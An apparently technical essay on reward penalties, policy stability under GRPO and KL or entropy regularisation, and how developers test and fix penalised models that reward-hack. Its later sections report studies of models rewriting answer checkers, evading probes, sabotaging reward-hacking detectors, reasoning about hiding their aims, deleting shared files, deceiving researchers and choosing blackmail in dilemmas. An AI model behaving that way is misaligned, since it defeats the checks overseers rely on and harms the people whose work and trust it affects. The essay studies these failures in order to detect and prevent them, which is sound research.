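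Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change can break any exact tie in favour of the preferred choice. The discontinuity that makes a policy fragile therefore also makes small penalties effective. In the example with four correct answers, penalties of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002 would select A just as surely as penalties a hundred times larger. Xu cites L1 as a successful tie-breaker, but L1's penalty is not small, at 0.3 for missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens. L1 is therefore good evidence that a length term can steer a model, but not that a tiny one can.

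### How much stability a penalty buys

The theorems establish that small enough changes do no harm when one response is best, but they don't specify how small. If the best response scores at least m higher than every other, changing every score by less than m/2 is small enough. The best response loses less than m/2 and any other response gains less than m/2, so the best response still has the highest score.

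With the original penalties, A scores 1 and the next best, B, scores 0.9. Any change below 0.05 therefore leaves A best, and lowering the weight on invented steps from 0.3 to 0.29 is well within that limit. Without penalties the margin is zero, so no change is small enough to be safe. A penalty that breaks a tie therefore adds some stability, and a larger penalty adds more. This is a reason not to use the smallest penalty that works, even though in theory all penalties that work are equally effective at selecting A.

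The margin gives much less protection against detector errors. Suppose the developers replace the detector for invented steps with one that classifies one response in a thousand differently. The average score hardly changes, but each affected response gains or loses 0.3. If A is affected, its score drops to 0.7 and B becomes the best response. If C is affected, its score rises to 1 and it ties with A. Xu also measures a change in the reward by the largest change to any single score, so this replacement doesn't count as small under the continuity theorem.

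Penalties also leave many ties in place, because answer A can be written in many ways. A response that ends "so x = 2" scores the same as one that ends "therefore x is 2". Xu accepts that language often violates the condition that there is a single best choice. The margin argument still works for whole groups of responses. If the best response without a fault scores at least m higher than every response with that fault, changing each score by less than m/2 can't put a faulty response on top. But because the penalty stabilises only the behaviour that its detector measures, the policy may still jump from one faultless wording to another, which does no harm, or from a plain answer to a flattering one, which might.

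A badly chosen penalty can make cheating and honest work earn the same average reward. If a detector catches every cheat, cheating earns 1 − p, where p is the penalty, and honest work earns the solve rate q. When q is 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 produces a tie, while constant cheating is the best policy at 0.49 and honest work is the best at 0.51. Real training seems less sensitive to the exact penalty, since all three penalties that Khalifa and colleagues tried kept cheating fairly rare.

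### What a jump costs

A second calculation shows a limit on how much a jump can lower the measured reward. Suppose no score changes by more than ε and a different response becomes the best. Under the new reward, this response scores at least as well as the old best response. Under the old reward, its score could have been lower by at most ε and the old best response's score higher by at most ε, so the gap between them was at most 2ε. For example, if the scores of two responses change from 1.01 and 1 to 1 and 1.01, the best policy switches completely, but the new best response scored only 0.01 lower under the old reward.

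Any serious harm must therefore come from what the reward doesn't measure. If the two responses are paraphrases, the switch does no harm. If they are A and C, with true values of 1 and 0.2, the switch lowers the true value by 0.8 but barely lowers the measured reward, so a developer watching the training reward would see no sign of it. I think the incomplete reward is the deeper problem, because switching between responses with nearly equal rewards is harmless when the reward covers everything the designers care about.

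Xu argues that policies matter more for language models than for game-playing systems because users read the text itself, while any route to a win will do in Go. That is true, but if users dislike something about the new text, the reward has omitted part of the true objective. Consistency can be part of that objective too. A company whose software relies on a model's usual style may object to a sudden change even if the new style is just as good.

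### Best policies and trained policies

These results concern exact optima, which no training run reaches. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards, so a trained model may keep the preferences it started with. Xu acknowledges that the theory leaves out the training noise from sampling responses and updating on small batches, and suggests that this noise shifts fragile policies and makes repeated runs differ.

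Some figures in *QLPO* fit that suggestion. Three runs of ordinary GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, identical except for their random seeds, had an average accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Response length averaged 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12% of the mean. Length, which did not affect the reward, varied much more between runs than accuracy, which determined it.

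But the same experiments also give reason to doubt that ties cause the variation in length. QLPO favours short correct answers, which should have reduced the variation if ties were the cause. Length still varied by about 12% with the DeepSeek model, and with a smaller Qwen model the variation rose from 12% to 17%. Three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, so length may just be noisy whether or not training favours short answers.

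The starting model also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its initial training and one from slightly later, on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. Random rewards favour no behaviour on average, so the theory does not predict the outcome. The two versions ended up with different results.

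### Xu's experiment

Xu tested the theory on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that handles images and text. Training used three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general requests), each with its own reward model.

The theory represents such training by a single effective reward, a weighted average of the separate rewards whose weights depend on the text so far. Averaging can create new ties. If refusing a request scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and answering it scores the reverse, equal weights give both responses a score of 0.5. A slight change in either reward then determines which response is best. The effective reward is a simplification that matches the actual training objective only in special cases, such as when all the classes draw on the same prompts and the weights are constant.

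The experiment compared three trained models:

- Model-1 was the baseline.
- Model-2 used the same data in the same proportions, but with a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but without about 200 ambiguous prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Both changes led to large shifts on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. Xu regards the first comparison as strong evidence that a small change in the reward can shift the final policy.

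The paper doesn't report how many scores the modified reward model changed or by how much, so it is unclear how small the change was. A modification that looks slight could still reverse the ranking of many responses. The paper also doesn't give the total number of prompts from which the 200 were removed. Those 200 lay on the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which safety benchmarks tend to test. Removing them may have taught the model a different boundary, which would be ordinary learning rather than a sign of instability.

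The paper also reports no repeated runs, so some of the difference could be chance. For comparison, three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model in *MLToolBench* (2026) had success rates with a standard deviation of at most 1 point, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two single runs would differ by more than about 2.8 points only one time in twenty. If the results of Xu's model varied as little as these, large shifts are unlikely to be chance.

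However, success rates may be steadier than other aspects of behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three runs of each. On a measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The averages for the two rewards differed by only 0.056. Repeated runs of Model-1 would be needed to tell whether safety and human-values scores are as steady as success rates or as erratic as this measure.

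Two different training programs gave comparable training curves and final performance, which counts in Xu's favour because it suggests that the results weren't wholly random. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, though.

Even a real and repeatable shift wouldn't establish a jump. An experimenter would have to make the change in the reward smaller and smaller and find that the change in behaviour didn't shrink with it. The other evidence that Xu reviews doesn't show this either, including the finding by Baker and colleagues that some cheating escaped the monitor after they penalised what it found, and experiments in which removing a whole dataset changed a model's performance on many tests. Xu acknowledges that the size of the change is unknown in both cases, and that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation. The theorems are sound, but nobody has yet shown that ties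 explain the large shifts seen in practice.

### When the training method is to blame

Training can also fail without any change to the reward function. Lee and colleagues trained a model twice with the same length reward, and accuracy held up in one run and collapsed in the other. If the collapsed run had merely reached another policy with nearly equal reward, its measured reward would have been almost as high as the stable run's. Based on final accuracies and average lengths on MATH-500, however, the stable run would earn about 1.03 per problem and the collapsed run about 0.76. The collapse was therefore a failure to optimise the reward, not a switch between nearly tied policies.

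Several features of the training method can cause such failures. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics while allowing only one kind of update at a time. Making likely tokens likelier was stable but soon stopped helping. Training collapsed when updates raised the probability of unlikely tokens or lowered that of likely ones. Lowering the probability of unlikely tokens often helped at first but eventually led to collapse too.

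Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, attribute part of the instability to clipping, the hard limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. They replaced it with a smooth penalty on large changes to the policy. On reasoning tasks, training stayed stable for longer than with clipping, and benchmark scores matched. Changes like these may help where no adjustment to a penalty would.

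GRPO has a discontinuity much like Xu's. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, two responses that score 1.01 and 1 get advantages of +1 and −1, and the signs reverse if the scores are 1 and 1.01. Near-ties can therefore have this effect in ordinary training, long before the policy gets near an optimum. Developers can remove this jump by leaving out the division, although Liu and colleagues found that doing so had drawbacks.

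### Spreading probability over several responses

Xu's proposed remedy for ties is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over several responses. The training objective becomes

reward + α × entropy

where entropy is highest when all responses are equally likely, and α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives each response a share of the probability proportional to exp(score / α). There is only one such policy for any set of scores, so it has no tied alternatives to jump to.

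Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the probability that moves from some choices to others is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

If we treat the whole response as one choice, the discount drops out and the limit is ε / 2α. The table shows what happens when two responses both score 1 and the first one's score rises to 1.01.

| Temperature α | First response's share before | Share after | Limit on the shift |
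|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 5 points |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% | 50 points |
| 0.001 | 50% | over 99.9% | none in practice |

At the lowest temperature, the formula gives a limit of 500 points, which rules nothing out because at most 100 points of probability can move. The best policy still changes continuously, but so steeply that a developer could hardly tell the change from a jump. The limit is also weak for long texts with rewards on individual tokens. With a discount of 0.999 and a temperature of 0.1, the formula guarantees a shift below 10 points only if the reward on each token changes by no more than 0.00002.

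A higher temperature weakens the penalties too. With the original penalties and one response of each kind, A gets 64% of the probability at a temperature of 0.1, B 24%, D 9% and C 3%. At 0.01, A gets over 99.9%. The smoothing softens a deliberate penalty of 0.1 just as much as an accidental change of the same size in a score. Making every penalty ten times larger would restore A's share at the higher temperature, but B would then score no better than a wrong answer.

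The bonus is also a problem for language because it rewards variety regardless of quality. Suppose one right answer scores 1 and a million wrong answers score 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the right answer is about 22,000 times as likely as any particular wrong one, but the wrong answers together still have 98% of the probability. Halving the temperature to 0.05 gives the right answer 99.8% of the probability. Real prompts have far more than a million bad responses, so developers have to keep the temperature low, where the guarantee is weakest. Xu also warns that entropy regularisation gives up some reward, can blur a model's output, and may leave appreciable probability on subtly flawed or fabricated text.

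### Staying close to a reference model

The KL penalty, which many GRPO set-ups already include, avoids the problem of the million bad responses. Xu treats it as a tie-breaker that selects the policy closest to the reference model. If the penalty has a weight of β, the best policy gives each whole response a share proportional to

reference probability × exp(score / β)

If the reference model almost never writes nonsense, the policy is very unlikely to write it here as well. The limit on how much probability can move also applies, with β in place of α, because the reference probabilities stay fixed when the reward changes.

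Suppose the reference model writes one response 90% of the time and a second response 10% of the time. If both score 1, the best policy keeps that split. If the second response's score rises to 1.01, its share grows to 10.9% when β is 0.1, 23% when β is 0.01, and over 99.9% when β is 0.001.

The last of those weights is the one Xu used in the experiment with the 72-billion-parameter model. With that term in the objective, the best policy has no true discontinuity, so the large shifts can't be direct examples of the jump in the theorems. They could still come from a very steep response to the reward, since at this weight the limit allows a complete change of behaviour once scores change by 0.002. (GRPO's normalisation rescales the rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide.)

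The trained model also inherits the reference model's faults. If the reference model writes C, with its invented steps, in nine responses out of ten, and A and C receive the same reward, the trained model will still write C nine times out of ten. Entropy regularisation would give C half of the probability at any temperature. Both policies are stable, but both often produce the invented steps.

### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

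Smoothness limits how far behaviour moves when the reward changes, but it doesn't bring the reward closer to the true objective. A natural response is to make the reward more accurate. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They call a reward model accurate if its average error is low on the distribution of data used to train it. They judge a policy by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, scaled so that the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

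Fluri and colleagues first show that if the training data gives every possible case some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the error has to be small in proportion to the probability of the rarest case. If that probability is one in a million and the developers will accept a regret of 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. This requirement can't be relaxed much, because their formula for the allowed error is within a factor of about 1.4 of the best possible.

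For any fixed level of reward model accuracy, many realistic datasets don't guarantee that the trained policy will behave well. The reward model can be badly wrong about rare responses without raising its average error much, and training may then make those responses more common. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model's training data includes plenty of ordinary harmful answers, but perhaps almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model could mistakenly score such an answer highly and still have a low average error.

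Adding a KL penalty provably doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the reference model writes a harmful response once in a million times, and that this response's true score is 0 while every other response scores 1. If the reward model gives the harmful response 2.4 and is right about everything else, its average error on the reference model's responses is only 0.0000024. But with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward writes the harmful response more than half the time. This happens even though the policy responds smoothly to changes in the reward.

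Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that such a reward model could exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they leave open how often such errors cause failures in practice. Reinforcement learning also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. In a run the size of Dynalize's, with 512 responses in each of 200 steps, a response with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing. Short training runs therefore provide some protection that the theorems don't account for, but this protection weakens in longer runs.

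## Testing a penalised model, and what to do when it fails

No theorem guarantees that a penalised policy will behave well, so developers have to test the one they trained. They can't rely on a drop in penalties during training, because penalties also drop when the detector starts to miss the fault. The table lists seven tests, starting with those that need no further training.

| Test | Mistake it catches |
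|---|---|
| Measure quality with something other than the training score | The training score rose while the model got worse |
| Check responses with a detector never used in training | The fault is still there, but the training detector misses it |
| Look for similar behaviours that the penalty does not name | One fault has replaced another |
| Try unfamiliar tasks | The fix works only on tasks like the training tasks |
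| Train with several penalty weights | The result depends on one particular setting |
| Train past the planned stop | The failure was coming, but later |
| Repeat the training with new random seeds | The good result was luck |

### Tests on one trained model

A model can avoid cheating and still solve no problems, so Wong and colleagues count a training run as failed if cheating responses outnumber correct ones or if the model solves fewer than half as many problems as it did before training. They measure solving with the loophole disabled, so that cheating can't raise the score, and compare the result with a model trained in the same environment without the loophole. Models trained with a penalty from a language-model judge solved only slightly more problems than the untrained model and far fewer than those trained without the loophole, which the cheating rate alone would not have shown.

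The measured rate of cheating also depends on how a developer counts it. On ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues report cheating as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If they reported it as a share of all solutions, a model that failed every test would have a rate of zero, which wouldn't show that it was honest. They also don't count a solution as cheating just because it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, since an ordinary bug can cause the same result.

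A low cheating rate doesn't prove that the training detector still works. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on cheating from the same environment suppressed cheating even in new runs. But in those runs, the model's internal activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. Judges also became less accurate during training, although more capable judges lost less accuracy.

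A developer should preferably keep a different kind of detector for testing from the one used in training, so that the two are less likely to miss the same responses. If a judge supplied the penalty, a probe is a good choice for the test. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another reason not to rely only on reading what a model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so checking its written reasoning may miss more of what led to an answer.

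Sometimes a developer can avoid using judges. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding and command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits that it does not cover.

A penalty needs the same kind of test, because even closely related models can find different cheats. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on a few examples of cheating, almost always cheated by rewriting the function that checked its answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had seen no such examples and cheated by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. If a developer had seen only the first cheat and penalised only changes to the checking function, the second cheat would still have received full reward. To test for this, the developer can block the penalised cheat, leave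 a similar one open and see whether the model uses it.

Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks can show whether a fault has spread beyond the training tasks, and whether a fix works there too. After reinforcement learning on the number puzzles, the share of Qwen3-8B's passing solutions that cheated on HumanEval, the benchmark of short functions, rose from about 3% to 17%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a good set of checks for fixes. It tested fixes for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, on a benchmark not used to develop them, in simulated conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best fixes held up in all three tests.

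Developers should also vary the conditions in which the model works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. When agents moved on to a new problem with no visible submissions, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A penalty tested only on agents working alone could therefore look much more effective than it would be in a team.

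### Tests that need more training

A developer can test the penalty weight by training at the chosen value and at values slightly above and below it, with several seeds for each because runs at the same weight also differ. Suppose the cheating rate varies between 2% and 5% across seeds at a weight of 0.5, but jumps to 30% in every run at 0.45. The weight is the likely cause, and 0.5 is too close to a point where behaviour changes sharply. The developer can choose a larger weight, or add a KL penalty or entropy regularisation to make behaviour change more gradually with the weight.

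Repeating this with smaller and smaller changes in the weight would also test Xu's theory directly. Trying a much wider range of weights is useful because, if a tenfold change has no effect, GRPO's normalisation may be cancelling the weight.

Training a model past its planned stopping point shows how close it is to failure. Wong and colleagues train their coding models for 400 steps because cheating can take hold early or late, and a short run might miss it. In the length experiments by Lee and colleagues, models that later collapsed still looked healthy at step 400. It is reasonable to start by training for about twice the planned length and saving checkpoints along the way. A failure far beyond the planned stop may not matter, because the developer can use an earlier checkpoint, but one just beyond it is a serious warning, because it could happen earlier with another seed.

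### How many runs are enough

If a design fails in a fraction f of training runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a design fails in one run out of five (f = 0.2), three runs will all succeed with probability 0.8³ = 51%, so a developer who stops there will miss the problem about half the time. The chance of missing it is 5.5% after 13 runs and 4.4% after 14, so it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

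| Share of runs that fail | Chance that three runs all succeed | Runs needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a set of clean runs. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ to 0.05 gives 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 19% for fourteen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty kept cheating low in all three runs, which is encouraging, but a design that fails in half of all runs would produce the same result one time in eight.

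Comparing two designs also takes more runs. If one fails in two runs out of ten and the other in five out of ten, the first may not be more reliable. Two equally reliable designs would show a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

Testing more responses from one trained model is no substitute for testing models from several training runs. Ten thousand responses give a precise cheating rate for that model, but the next training run could produce a model with a different rate. This matters a great deal to a developer who plans to reuse the reward, but less to one who will release that exact model and never retrain it.

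Few developers can afford to train a large model 14 times. They can repeat the runs on a smaller model with the same reward and detector, although a larger model may learn cheats that the smaller one doesn't. They can also stop at the first failure. If a design fails one time in five, this takes five runs on average.

### How outside testers measure cheating

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less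 Than Rivals*).

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A penalty for editing tests would not have covered that deletion.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average cheating rate of 4%, but the relevant rate for a company whose work resembles that scenario is 100%.

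The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. A language model reads each agent's full record of reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cheats that people had identified to estimate how many the monitor misses. Because the monitor can still miss some, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

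Developers also run such tests before release, and the results can lead them to withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. The decision shows the value of testing the finished model, however it was trained.

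These results are weak evidence about the training reward. A model may rarely cheat because a penalty worked, because its training tasks had few loopholes, or because its developer removed bad examples from the data. A high cheating rate doesn't prove that a penalty failed, since the developer may never have used one. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on Gray Swan's test, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but we can't tell why from the scores alone. We also can't tell from them how OpenAI got from GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate on the tracker.

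Outside testers can't assess policy stability, because they have only the finished model. They can measure its quality, look for hidden faults and try unfamiliar tasks, but only the developer can retrain it with a different penalty weight or random seed.

### Closing the loophole

When a penalised model fails these tests, the first remedy to consider is making the fault impossible or unrewarding. For tasks like Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the files the model may edit separate from a checker it can only read. If the checker also stored the original puzzle, both cheats described above would stop working.

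Closing a loophole requires control over the training task but no detector, so the model can't learn to satisfy a detector instead of doing the work. There is also good evidence for this remedy, since models that Wong and colleagues trained without the loophole solved many more problems than those trained with the loophole and an ordinary probe or judge as a penalty. However, somebody has to find the loophole before closing it.

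Two other environments in the same study show how this gets harder outside programming. In one, the model answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with a doctor's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The developer could close this loophole by removing the 0.5, but only because there is a reference answer. When the reward comes from users' approval, the developer can't separate the reward for flattery from the reward for help so neatly.

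In the other environment, the model writes short biographies and earns reward for the number of facts, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. It can increase its reward by adding claims it isn't sure of. File permissions can't prevent this, and a reward that stopped counting facts would favour vague biographies, so the developer needs a better way of checking facts or a better detector. For both environments, Wong and colleagues used lessons from the coding experiments to design better monitors, and some of these kept faults at the level seen before training.

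### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that cheating in training can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere. They used synthetic documents or prompts to teach a pretrained Anthropic model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats were possible.

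The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, though nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims.

Standard safety training on chat conversations gave good behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem solved. Three remedies did work:

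- preventing the model from cheating in the first place;
- making the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

Penalties belong to the first of these, and the finding strengthens the case for using them. A penalty that prevents cheating can also prevent the harm that would have followed. But if the model learns to cheat in ways the detector misses, the wider harm may still occur while a low penalty count reassures the developer.

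The third remedy is inoculation prompting, which here took a one-line change to the training prompt. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The study used documents or prompts to make sure the model knew how to cheat, so it doesn't show how often such misbehaviour would arise without them.

### Permitting the behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting permits the unwanted behaviour only during training. The usual explanation is that a model told to cheat is following instructions when it does so, so training is less likely to make it cheat in general, and it should behave normally without the instruction. The instructions in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, explain that some training tasks have flaws, describe a few known exploits, and tell the model that using them is helpful because it exposes the flaws.

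The method requires control over the training prompt and a general idea of the fault, but no detector, so it is easy to try early. Some of the best evidence comes from supervised training, where a model learns from fixed examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training models on code that cheats its tests. Models trained with an inoculating instruction cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same code without one. With two of the four instructions tested, they did better than the original model, although every training example was a cheat.

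Inoculation gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning, according to the review of earlier work in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). This may be partly because the model writes its own training examples, so an instruction that encourages cheating leaves fewer honest solutions for training to reinforce. The same effect may explain why inoculation held back honest solving early in the Countdown-Code runs, although it nearly eliminated cheating once Khalifa and colleagues withdrew permission to cheat. A variant called recontextualization may help. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages cheating, and is then trained on them under a prompt that permits it.

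Researchers also disagree about why inoculation works. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 analysis that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. The earlier supervised experiments suggest this can't be the whole explanation, because four unrelated instructions did much worse than instructions to cheat.

Another finding cited there is that statements resembling an inoculation prompt can trigger bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. Developers should therefore test the finished model both without the inoculation prompt and with similar wording, including a plain request not to cheat. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so it is already part of ordinary practice.

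### Teaching the reasons

Another remedy is to teach the model why a behaviour is wrong, in the hope that it will apply the reasons to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example responses and measured how often it then took the unethical option.

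| Training examples | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that more often discuss the ethics | about 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

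The second row is the closest to a penalty, since it targets a known failure directly. Most of these experiments used supervised training, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The advice examples achieved as much as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the model, faces the dilemma in them. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, as most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why.

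Direct training on similar dilemmas improved results on those dilemmas but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. The same warning applies to any penalty whose detector is also the main test of success.

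Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In the experiments, this kind of improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training also helped, even when the tools were useless for the request. This agrees with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training carries over better to work as an agent.

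To teach reasons, a developer needs a clear statement of the principles and a capable model to write and revise the examples. A small amount of text can be enough. But the main test was about ethical dilemmas, so it is unclear how much this approach would help with padded reasoning or a missed word limit. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one way of getting round a model's safeguards.

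Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey, an interpretability researcher there, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models against the wider misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

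These findings are consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where direct training also generalised poorly and only some kinds of training did better. But they make it risky to assume that a successful method will work on a new model or a different fault. For broad failures of character, there is better evidence for teaching reasons than for direct training. If the model is cheating on a task with a flawed checker, closing the loophole has more evidence behind it than teaching reasons.

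### Choosing what to do

A developer whose penalised model has failed a test can work through these options in order:

1. If runs with the same reward end very differently, look for a fault in the training method before adjusting the penalty.
2. If the model can tamper with its checker, or the reward pays for the fault directly, close the loophole and train again.
3. If the fault came from earlier training examples, filter them out, as worked well in Countdown-Code.
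4. If the fault is narrow and a detector separates good responses from bad ones reliably, keep the penalty. Check its weight against the break-even rule, and keep a second detector for testing.
5. If the developer can't close the loophole and no detector is reliable enough, try inoculation prompting, and test the model without the permission.
6. If the fault also appears in unrelated tasks, make the safety training more varied and teach the reasons behind it. Judge the result on situations that played no part in the training.
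7. If the model still fails and the cause is unknown, don't release it.
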